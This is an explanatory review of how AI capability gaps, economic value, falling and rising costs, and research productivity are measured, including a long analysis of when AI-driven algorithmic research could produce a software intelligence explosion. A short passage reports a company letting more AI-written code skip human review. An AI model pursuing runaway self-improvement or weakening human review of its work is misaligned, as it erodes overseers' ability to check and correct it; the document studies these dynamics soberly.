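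The gap in time horizon widens indefinitely, but the gap on tasks of any fixed length grows, peaks and then closes. Longer tasks have a later and higher peak. The gap peaks at about 34 points in late 2026 on one-hour tasks and at about 47 points around the end of 2027 on four-hour tasks. Gundlach and colleagues had seen a similar delay when they required several correct answers on MMLU instead of one.

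Fogelson and colleagues say these are illustrations. The dates are already doubtful because time horizons have recently doubled much faster than every seven months. Faster growth would make the peaks come earlier but wouldn't change which gaps close. The follower's results are all hypothetical, since nobody measured the time horizon of a model with a fixed training budget.

The gap between the leader and the follower is the same in every column if it is measured by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the follower's time horizon today matches the leader's from four months ago, so does its success rate on tasks of any given length, because the two rise together. In this example, the follower is about ten months behind at the start of 2025 and 4.4 years behind at the start of 2033. That is its longest lag up to that point, even though it then trails by only three percentage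 points on one-hour tasks.

### What the theorems leave out

The results describe the long run, which may come too late to matter. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the years in which the leader is far ahead could be a "governance window", when regulators need to deal with only a few developers. If a dangerous capability is fully useful once a model crosses some threshold, its eventual spread to cheap models could be the most important consequence. Restricting a rival's access to chips would only delay the rival in gaining such a capability, but it could preserve a gap on a mighty metric indefinitely.

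Compute also has to keep growing. In the $1,000 example, the leader would be spending about $340 million on a training run after ten years and over $100 trillion after 20, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Its spending would have to slow well before the gap in loss reached 0.01 nats. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the classification still holds if compute grows more slowly, as a power of time (say t³ for the follower and t⁶ for the leader), although gaps then take longer to close. With much slower growth, unbounded metrics could behave differently. If compute kept growing for both but the leader's spending no longer grew faster than the follower's, the leader's compute would stay a fixed multiple of the follower's, so its lead in nines would stop widening.

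The follower depends on improvements in hardware and shared algorithms that it doesn't fund. If these stopped, its compute would stop growing and it would never catch up, even on a bounded test. Leading companies may also keep some of their improvements secret, which would slow the follower down. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier has come mainly from more compute, and that technical improvements have had their largest effects below the frontier, by fitting existing capabilities into smaller and cheaper models. Assuming a single rate of algorithmic progress for both developers is therefore a simplification, and may understate the follower's progress.

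Fogelson and colleagues can't classify a reward that depends on rank as meek or mighty, because it depends on two developers' compute at once. Suppose a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest on a test. A model that scores 99.9% wins the whole contract over one that scores 99.8%, just as it would with a lead of 30 points. The gap in scores can therefore shrink towards zero while the gap in reward stays the same.

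### Gaps between real developers

Published comparisons are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Stanford HAI reported that the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU during 2024, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a programming test. Both tests have a maximum score, so the gaps would have closed eventually even if the Chinese developers had been falling further behind in compute. But the maximum scores probably don't fully explain the convergence. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the leading closed model's advantage over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) fell from 8.0% to 1.7% on Chatbot Arena, which uses Elo-style ratings. Percentage differences in such ratings mean little, but the ratings have no maximum that could have caused the gap to shrink.

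More recently, open-weight models seem to have fallen slightly further behind. Epoch AI put their lag at three months, or about seven points on its capability index, in October 2025, and at four months, or eight points, for the first five months of 2026. Measuring the lag in months avoids the problem of spacing on the index, but the result still depends on which abilities the tests cover. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

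None of these comparisons tests the theorems directly, because open-weight and Chinese developers have also been increasing their budgets. Gundlach and colleagues came closer by holding the follower's resources fixed. When they compared the best model overall with the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, converged quickly. When they fixed the number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, and they called the data inconclusive.

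## Does economic value rise faster than the technical measures?

Economic value can rise faster than the technical measures, because a model's work on some tasks is worth nothing until it is reliable. But in two experiments in which professionals used models of different sizes, a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by only 12% in one and about 6% in the other. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than these gains would suggest, but revenue also depends on how many people use AI, how much they use it and what they pay.

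### Thresholds and weak links

Suppose a company earns $20 each time a model handles a customer's request correctly and loses $200 each time it gets one wrong. The company breaks even at a success rate of 91%, so it won't use a less reliable model.

| Success rate | Nines of reliability | Value per request |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7 | none (the company doesn't use the model) |
| 90% | 1 | none (the company doesn't use the model) |
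| 95% | 1.3 | $9.00 |
| 99% | 2 | $17.80 |
| 99.9% | 3 | $19.78 |

Value is convex around the threshold, so equal improvements in the model bring growing gains. Going from 80% to 90% adds nothing, while going from 90% to 95% adds $9. Above the threshold, value is concave when measured against nines, because the third nine adds only $1.98. The company's profits would stay flat for a long time, climb suddenly and then level off.

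Weak links can also make value convex. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, each step of production preserves some share of the product's full value, and the shares multiply:

value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Improving one step in making a product adds more value when the other steps are already done well. Suppose a product takes ten steps, and its value is that of a perfect product multiplied by the quality of each step. Raising one step from 80% to 90% adds about 4% of the perfect product's value if the other nine are at 90%, and about 9% if they are at 99%.

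But the same formula caps the product's value if AI improves only some of the steps. If a person does the tenth step at 90% quality, the product can't be worth more than 90% of V, however good the model becomes at the other nine.

Limited demand has a similar effect. A firm with 1,000 invoices a month gains little from a model that could process a million. Competition can also reduce the money earned from work that is as useful as before, because firms with access to the same model may cut their prices until customers receive most of the benefit.

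### Experiments with models of different sizes

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators work either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each text took about ten minutes to translate without AI. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the time per task fell by 12.3%, grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale and earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. Slower translators gained more, with their time falling by 21%, compared with 5% for faster ones.

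If earnings per minute rose by that 16.1% with every tenfold increase in compute, they would grow as compute to the power 0.065. This exponent is less than half the 0.15 for reducible loss and about an eighth of the exponent for METR's time horizon. The earnings came from an artificial pay scheme, with a bonus for each translation that scored at least six out of seven.

The gains from compute look steady when measured in time per task, but they grow when measured in tasks per hour. Merali fitted a straight line to task time against log compute, so each tenfold increase in compute saves about the same number of seconds. Suppose a translation takes 400 seconds and each tenfold increase saves 50. The translator's output then rises from 9 texts an hour to 10.3, 12 and 14.4, a larger gain each time. The line can't continue indefinitely, because it would eventually reach zero seconds.

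A second study under the same title, Merali (2025), tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models, on tasks that took 26 minutes on average. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time by about 6%, but this was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). The evidence was clearer that each year of model progress, from compute and better methods together, cut the time by about 8%.

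Over the same year of progress, base earnings per minute rose by about 23 cents, or 18% of the average for people with AI. That looks much larger than the 8% saving in time, even though base pay for each acceptable task was fixed, probably because averaging earnings per minute gives extra weight to people who finish very quickly.

The second study also graded the models' own answers on tasks that didn't require outside tools. A tenfold increase in compute raised these grades by 0.51 points out of seven, and the best models averaged over 6, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. People with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved on the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. The pay scheme doesn't explain this, since submitting the best models' answers unchanged would usually have earned them a bonus. Some may have relied on the model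 only lightly, since participants rated their own use of it at 3.59 out of five.

In this experiment, the human user limited the gains from compute. A company would have seen quality rise with compute if it let the model work alone, but no change if it gave the same model to its staff.

Neither experiment could capture the value of longer time horizons, because the tasks were too short. A ten-minute translation reveals little about whether a model can complete a week's work. The second study also gave participants only a text chatbot, which may explain why the benefits were much smaller on tasks that required tools such as spreadsheets.

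Merali uses the second study's results to project a gain of about 20% in US productivity over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of work exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of the cost (57%) and the rise in productivity on the exposed tasks (175%). This treats the productivity rise as a cost saving. A person who is 175% more productive does the same work in 64% less time, and using 64% in the calculation gives about 7%. If the mix of tasks in the economy stayed the same, as Merali assumes, AI would save only 11% of costs even if it did all the exposed work instantly and for free.

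### Benchmarks built from paid work

Another approach is to test models on the kind of work that people are paid to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which.

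On a subset of 220 tasks, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. Scores for OpenAI's models had risen roughly linearly over time. Since training compute was growing exponentially, this linear rise is close to the log-linear pattern of many technical measures. Patwardhan and colleagues say their measure has no upper limit, because they could replace the human professionals with increasingly strong models as the baseline. Against the same human work, however, no model can score above 100%.

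Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval with two similar tests.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |

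The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects from a freelancing website. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. The best scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both rose by a factor of about 1.6 between the two sets of results.

The two increases are worth very different amounts. Suppose an expert lets a model try first, spends an hour checking the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. If a share w of the results are good enough and the task takes H hours by hand, the average time is

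1 + (1 − w)H

On a seven-hour GDPval task, the rise in success rate from 47.6% to 74% cuts the expert's expected time from 4.7 hours to 2.8. On a 29-hour freelance project, checking the AI's work takes the expert more time than it saves if the success rate is 2.5%, but at 4% the expert saves about ten minutes overall. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed several arrangements of this kind and found that they could save time and money.

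The GDPval estimate is probably generous, because its tasks come with complete instructions and all the necessary context. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to mean that people delegate more work and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI takes over whole jobs. They also suspect that the software used for the Remote Labor Index limited the models' performance.

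### What revenue measures

Revenue counts only what customers will pay for, and unlike a benchmark score, it has no fixed maximum. Companies usually report it as a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

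These figures vary in reliability. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) uses a figure from the company. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on one unnamed source for its end-of-July figure, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) also cites unnamed sources. If the Axios figure is right, either OpenAI's revenue grew by about three-quarters within weeks or the earlier figure counted something different. The Decoder adds that some of the totals are inflated because OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue and Anthropic shares part of its revenue with Amazon and Google.

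Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, measured from when each company first reported $1 billion in annualized revenue. If training compute grew fivefold a year at both companies, revenue would rise as compute to the power 1.4 at Anthropic and 0.76 at OpenAI. Anthropic would then seem to have increasing returns to compute and OpenAI diminishing returns, although they sell models of similar ability.

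The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The index rises 14 points a year, so this estimate implies revenue growth of about 8.6-fold a year, close to Anthropic's record. OpenAI's growth corresponds to a tenfold increase for every 26 points.

The difference is easier to understand if revenue is split into its parts:

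revenue = number of users × tasks per user × price per task

Capability affects all three, but each can also change when capability does not. A company that signs up twice as many customers for the same model doubles its revenue. If the price of a task falls tenfold and customers buy five times as many tasks, revenue halves even though AI is doing five times as much work.

Sales also depend on a company's home market and business model. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the leaders in capability in early 2026. Revenue may also have plenty of room to grow through heavier use. Epoch AI's polling, described in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, finds that people who use AI at work still mostly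 use it for only part of a task.

Revenue is good evidence that customers find the models worth buying, but it doesn't reliably show how much a given increase in compute improved them. Revenue has grown since 2023 both because the models got better and because more people adopted a new product. Adoption would have raised revenue for a while even if the models had stopped improving.

### More code than finished software

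In software, AI has increased activity much more than finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, 2026).

A simple bottleneck could produce a gap of this size. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and design, testing and review take the rest. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, they can produce 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, they could produce only 56% more. These shares are hypothetical, and part of the gap may exist because some of the extra activity produced less useful code.

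*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set out to double its developers' output. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, but the company kept up by letting more of them skip human review rather than by making reviewers faster. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests written by AI were larger, and after the company introduced its target, they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

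Whether output really doubled depends on what the lost reviews would have caught. If automated review catches as much, the company has removed a bottleneck. If it misses serious faults, the count of pull requests overstates the gain, and the company will have to deal with the faults later.

### Cheaper at a fixed level, more expensive at the frontier

The cost of using AI is falling quickly for any given level of performance, but the cost of using the best available model has been rising. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token. Price per token alone can mislead, because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question.

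Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and nearly twelvefold on a mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, the estimated fall was about fivefold, but the data were too sparse to rule out no change. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year.

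Both can be true because the cost of a task is the amount of inference it takes multiplied by the price of that inference. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference. The old score then costs a tenth of what it did originally, and the better score costs ten times that original amount.

Progress is also slower for customers whose budgets don't grow. On GPQA-Diamond, holding the cost fixed roughly halved the rate of improvement. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year if spending could increase, but to only 66% if it couldn't. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

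Ord argues that charts of the time horizon leave out this cost. He estimates that over about seven years, the number of parameters in leading models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls so quickly. Falling costs help a business that can wait a year for a task to become affordable more than one that always needs the strongest model.

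Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling depend on how researchers measure quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 using a capability scale built from benchmark scores. The price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so almost all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall much faster, by a factor of 13 a year, but its figure tracks the cheapest way to complete a task at a given level of performance, while Zhu's covers the whole market.

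Zhu's figure also depends on how far apart the capability scale places the models, not just on how it ranks them. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking (the correlation was 0.998), but it cut the estimated rate of price decline by more than half under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments.

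Zhu couldn't tell whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen, and withdrew an earlier result. Zhu had only one set of measurements of how many tokens each model used per task, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall, so they can't confirm or refute it.

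## Which measure of capability drives an intelligence-explosion feedback loop?

AI companies can spend revenue on more chips, use them to train better models, and earn more revenue. In a second feedback loop, which needs no extra chips, AI systems do research that makes algorithms more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this research loop to work faster than the revenue loop. If the research loop speeds up with every round, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

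The outcome of an intelligence-explosion feedback loop depends on how much extra research a gain in efficiency makes possible. The standard equation for the loop doesn't include log-loss, accuracy or Elo ratings.

### The law of motion

The equation comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, so when A doubles, the same performance takes half the compute. R is research input, the total effort going into better algorithms, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, a more precise version of Bostrom's recalcitrance, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research input stays fixed, the growth rate of A falls by 29%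 each time A doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that R rises in proportion to A because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1, stays exponential if it equals 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table uses a λ of 0.6 and assumes the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| λ/β | β | Time for the tenth doubling |
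|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 31 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 6.4 months |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.8 months |

In the last two rows, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 15 years and five years respectively. Real algorithms presumably have limits, so Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) models the distance to those limits as well as the initial speed-up.

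The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

Researchers can estimate λ/β without knowing either exponent. If efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Whitfill and colleagues used the same ratio in their forecast of time horizons, but with experimental compute as the only research input.

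*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the ratio. Eth and Davidson (2025) put it between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, from computer vision, is 1.2. Other researchers have estimated 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Most of these estimates are above the threshold, but several of the ranges extend below it, including Davidson and Houlden's, which runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

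### Why the capability scale cancels out

Measuring efficiency still requires a performance test but, as with effective compute, the test only has to identify two models that perform equally well.

The distances between scores might seem to matter if the loop has a capability score in the middle, so that efficiency raises capability and capability raises research effort. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

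return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is set to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a 1% gain in efficiency is estimated to add 0.065 points. The loop then accelerates if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

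If Epoch AI doubled every score on its index, each extra point would need to raise research effort by only 7.5%. But a given gain in efficiency would also add twice as many points, so the product of the two terms would stay the same. Stretching the index unevenly wouldn't change the product either, as long as both terms used the same score.

The 15% threshold depends on how quickly the index rises with compute. At the slower rate estimated from Meta's Llama models, about three points per doubling, the threshold would be about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort has recently increased by about 9% per point. Their estimate comes from a survey of Anthropic staff that probably overstates the increase.

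Whether growth counts as accelerating also depends on the scale, as it did in Bostrom's equation. In the first row of the table above, where λ/β is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the amount added to A each year keeps rising. Whether A would become infinite at a finite date is a better test because the answer is the same for A and its logarithm. In Tadepalli's model, this would happen if and only if the growth rate of A kept rising.

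Only some capabilities drive the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from broader abilities that matter to the economy. An AI could become very good at optimising training code, where it can check its own results, without improving much at messier work. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, while a broad capability index or economic output would not.

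### More copies, faster copies and better researchers

The simplest way to convert efficiency into research input is to count copies of an AI researcher. If each copy needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many, so R is proportional to A.

The relevant measure is the efficiency of running models, which can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training them. Tadepalli's main evidence is that the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on the GPQA-Diamond science test has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Because this evidence covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency, which gives an overall gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff, the measure of research input, have grown about 2.4-fold a year. On these figures λ/β is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

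As Ord noted in his essay for Forethought, better algorithms lower only a constant. But in an intelligence-explosion feedback loop, that constant determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run.

Counting copies assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection applies to both Eth and Davidson's model and the AI Futures Project's, because each measures research effort on a single scale.

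Efficiency gains can also make each copy faster. One researcher working ten times as fast supplies as much labor as ten working at normal speed, but can use the result of each experiment to plan the next. Increasing speed should therefore lead to less of the duplication that λ represents than adding copies does.

The third possibility is to make each researcher better. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold gain in effective compute could together produce three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best would be a tenfold improvement in rank. The estimate covers gains from better algorithms once AI can already do all AI research.

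Some forecasters express skill in standard deviations instead of ranks. If skill follows a bell curve, a 20-fold improvement in rank is a gain of about 1.6 standard deviations for someone who starts at the top 25% mark, 1.0 at the top 1% mark, and 0.8 at the top 0.1% mark. A model in which each tenfold increase in compute improves rank by a fixed factor therefore shows diminishing returns in standard deviations.

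Neither scale measures how much more research the better researcher produces. The table shows why this matters, assuming that λ/β is 1.2 and efficiency rises tenfold. It treats extra speed like extra copies and assumes the improvement in rank is one standard deviation. If research input rises as A^m, the loop accelerates when m × λ/β is above 1.

| Conversion | Research input | m | m × λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
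| All of the gain goes into copies | 10× | 1 | 1.2 |
| Greenblatt's mix, with no value for skill | 3.75× | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Greenblatt's mix, one standard deviation doubles output | 7.5× | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Greenblatt's mix, one standard deviation multiplies output by five | 19× | 1.27 | 1.53 |

The feedback loop slows down in the second row, is close to the threshold in the third and accelerates strongly in the fourth, even though the algorithms improve by the same amount in each. Eth and Davidson's ratio therefore can't show whether the loop accelerates without an assumption about how much research an extra standard deviation of skill adds, and there is little evidence on that.

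Cunningham and colleagues offer another conversion, based on an older study of how far developers can trade training compute for inference compute. It suggests that one point on the Epoch index is equivalent to 15% to 30% more inference compute. A 1% gain in efficiency would then be equivalent to 1% to 2% more AI labour, which is one to two times the gain measured by counting copies.

However, AI labour is only part of research. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the effect on total research effort is the effect on AI labour multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half at the higher estimate and essentially the whole budget at the lower one. Companies haven't published this share.

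### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Much of the rest of the budget pays for compute to run experiments, and a million AI researchers might achieve little if they had to queue for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, formalize this objection with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that the amount of hardware is fixed.

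| How well labour replaces research compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | λ/β is above 1 |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1) | λ/β times labour's share is above 1 |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

In the middle case, if labour and compute each have a share of one half, λ/β has to exceed 2, which is higher than any of the central estimates above. In the last case, extra labour eventually stops helping, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

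They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of wages, headcount and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model uses raw research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. Their second model uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

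The results differ because the two models use different prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if compute could replace staff. But the largest AI models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted more of their budgets to experiments, which suggests that experiments were essential.

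The second model better matches the worry about compute, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a constant one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments each company could run, and they warn that their estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define experiments differently, but neither gives much reason to trust a constant ratio.

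Supporters of an explosion can also reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and try things on small models first. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a company that can learn the same thing from an experiment one-thousandth the size gets 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Such a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. But if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the supply of useful experiments would grow without more chips.

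Even if compute does become a bottleneck, progress could first speed up a great deal. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates the greatest possible speed-up with fixed compute and unlimited cognitive labour:

greatest speed-up = α^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α is the weight on compute, which Davidson sets at 0.5, and ρ is negative. With σ at 0.71, progress could be at most about six times as fast as today. Davidson gives a range of economic estimates for σ, from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the limit between about two and 100 times today's pace. A 100-fold speed-up would be enormous, although diminishing returns would eventually slow progress down.

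Compute might also limit which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 3.5. Improvements that depend on scale can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers with enough compute to use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, automated researchers might find excellent algorithms that nobody had enough compute to use. But human researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, automated researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work without extra compute.

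### When one slow task remains

The argument so far assumes that AI can do all the research work. If it can do only some of it, the remaining tasks can limit overall progress, as testing and review can in software. Suppose a project has five stages that each take a person a week, and AI makes the stages instant one at a time. Automating the first stage cuts the project from five weeks to four, which makes it only 1.25 times as fast. Automating four stages cuts it to one week, which makes it five times as fast. The project still takes a week until AI automates the fifth stage too.

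Bottlenecks can also occur inside an algorithm. If two necessary parts of training each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until AI has used up the gains in the parts it can improve.

Tadepalli's model is less strict than the five-stage example, because people can move to the tasks that AI can't do, and more work on one task can partly make up for less on another. The table uses the model's formula to show research output relative to that of human researchers working alone. It sets σ, which here describes how easily research tasks replace one another, to 0.61.

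| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 9× human labour | AI labour 99× human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2× | 5.5× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 10× | 68× | about 370× |
| 99% | 10× | 100× | about 130,000× |

Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks AI can do. When AI can do half the tasks, increasing AI labour 11-fold raises output by only 30%, because people still have to do the other half. When AI labour is nine times human labour, going from 90% of tasks to 99% adds nothing, because there isn't enough AI labour to take advantage of the change. Efficiency supplies that labour. An intelligence explosion therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

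Full automation isn't strictly necessary. In Tadepalli's model people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly enough. The two conditions are

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

In this version, A is the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, AI labour per chip rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon affects the feedback loop only through this conversion to a share of work automated, and a different mix of long and short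 tasks would give a different result for the same models.

The conversion is probably the weakest part of the argument. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks close to its own horizon, so task length doesn't separate what a model can do from what it can't. METR also chose its tasks to test AI, and their lengths may not be spread like those of the work inside an AI company. However, the estimate leaves a large margin for error. The left-hand side of the capability condition is 3.45, compared with the required 1, although the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

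The left-hand side of the efficiency condition is the 1.07 from counting copies, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew values for all the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a shortage of that compute could prevent an explosion even where both conditions hold.

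## What have measurements of AI research productivity found?

In tests from 2026, Anthropic's Claude models made one training program 52 times as fast and another only about 1.5% faster. People had already spent nearly two years speeding up the second program, so far fewer speedups remained. Neither result measures how much AI speeds up research as a whole. According to AI companies' own figures, AI is doing a rapidly growing share of the work, but Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

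### How the expenditure horizon works

To compare agents with people on equal terms, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the amount of money that buys the same improvement from an agent as from a person. Below that amount the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. If s_A(x) is the score an agent reaches after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the score a person reaches, METR defines the horizon as

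the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

The time horizon counts each task as a pass or a fail, while the expenditure horizon takes into account the size of the improvement. The expenditure horizon also expresses wages and the costs of experiments and running the agent in one currency.

AI agents tend to outperform people on small budgets but fall behind on large ones. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can find only some kinds of improvement, like a picker who can reach only the lower branches. The agent finds the easy improvements quickly and cheaply, then slows down. Running it a second time doesn't double the gain, because it already found most of the improvements it can find in the first run.

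Suppose a person can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500, while an agent gets the first 1% for $500 and another 0.5% for the next $3,250. The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,750, the amount at which both have made the program 1.5% faster. But a sensible manager would switch to people after spending $500 on the agent, because its later improvements cost more than theirs. The agent's value to the manager is therefore the $2,000 it saves on the first 1%. METR says this saving reflects economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but is harder to estimate.

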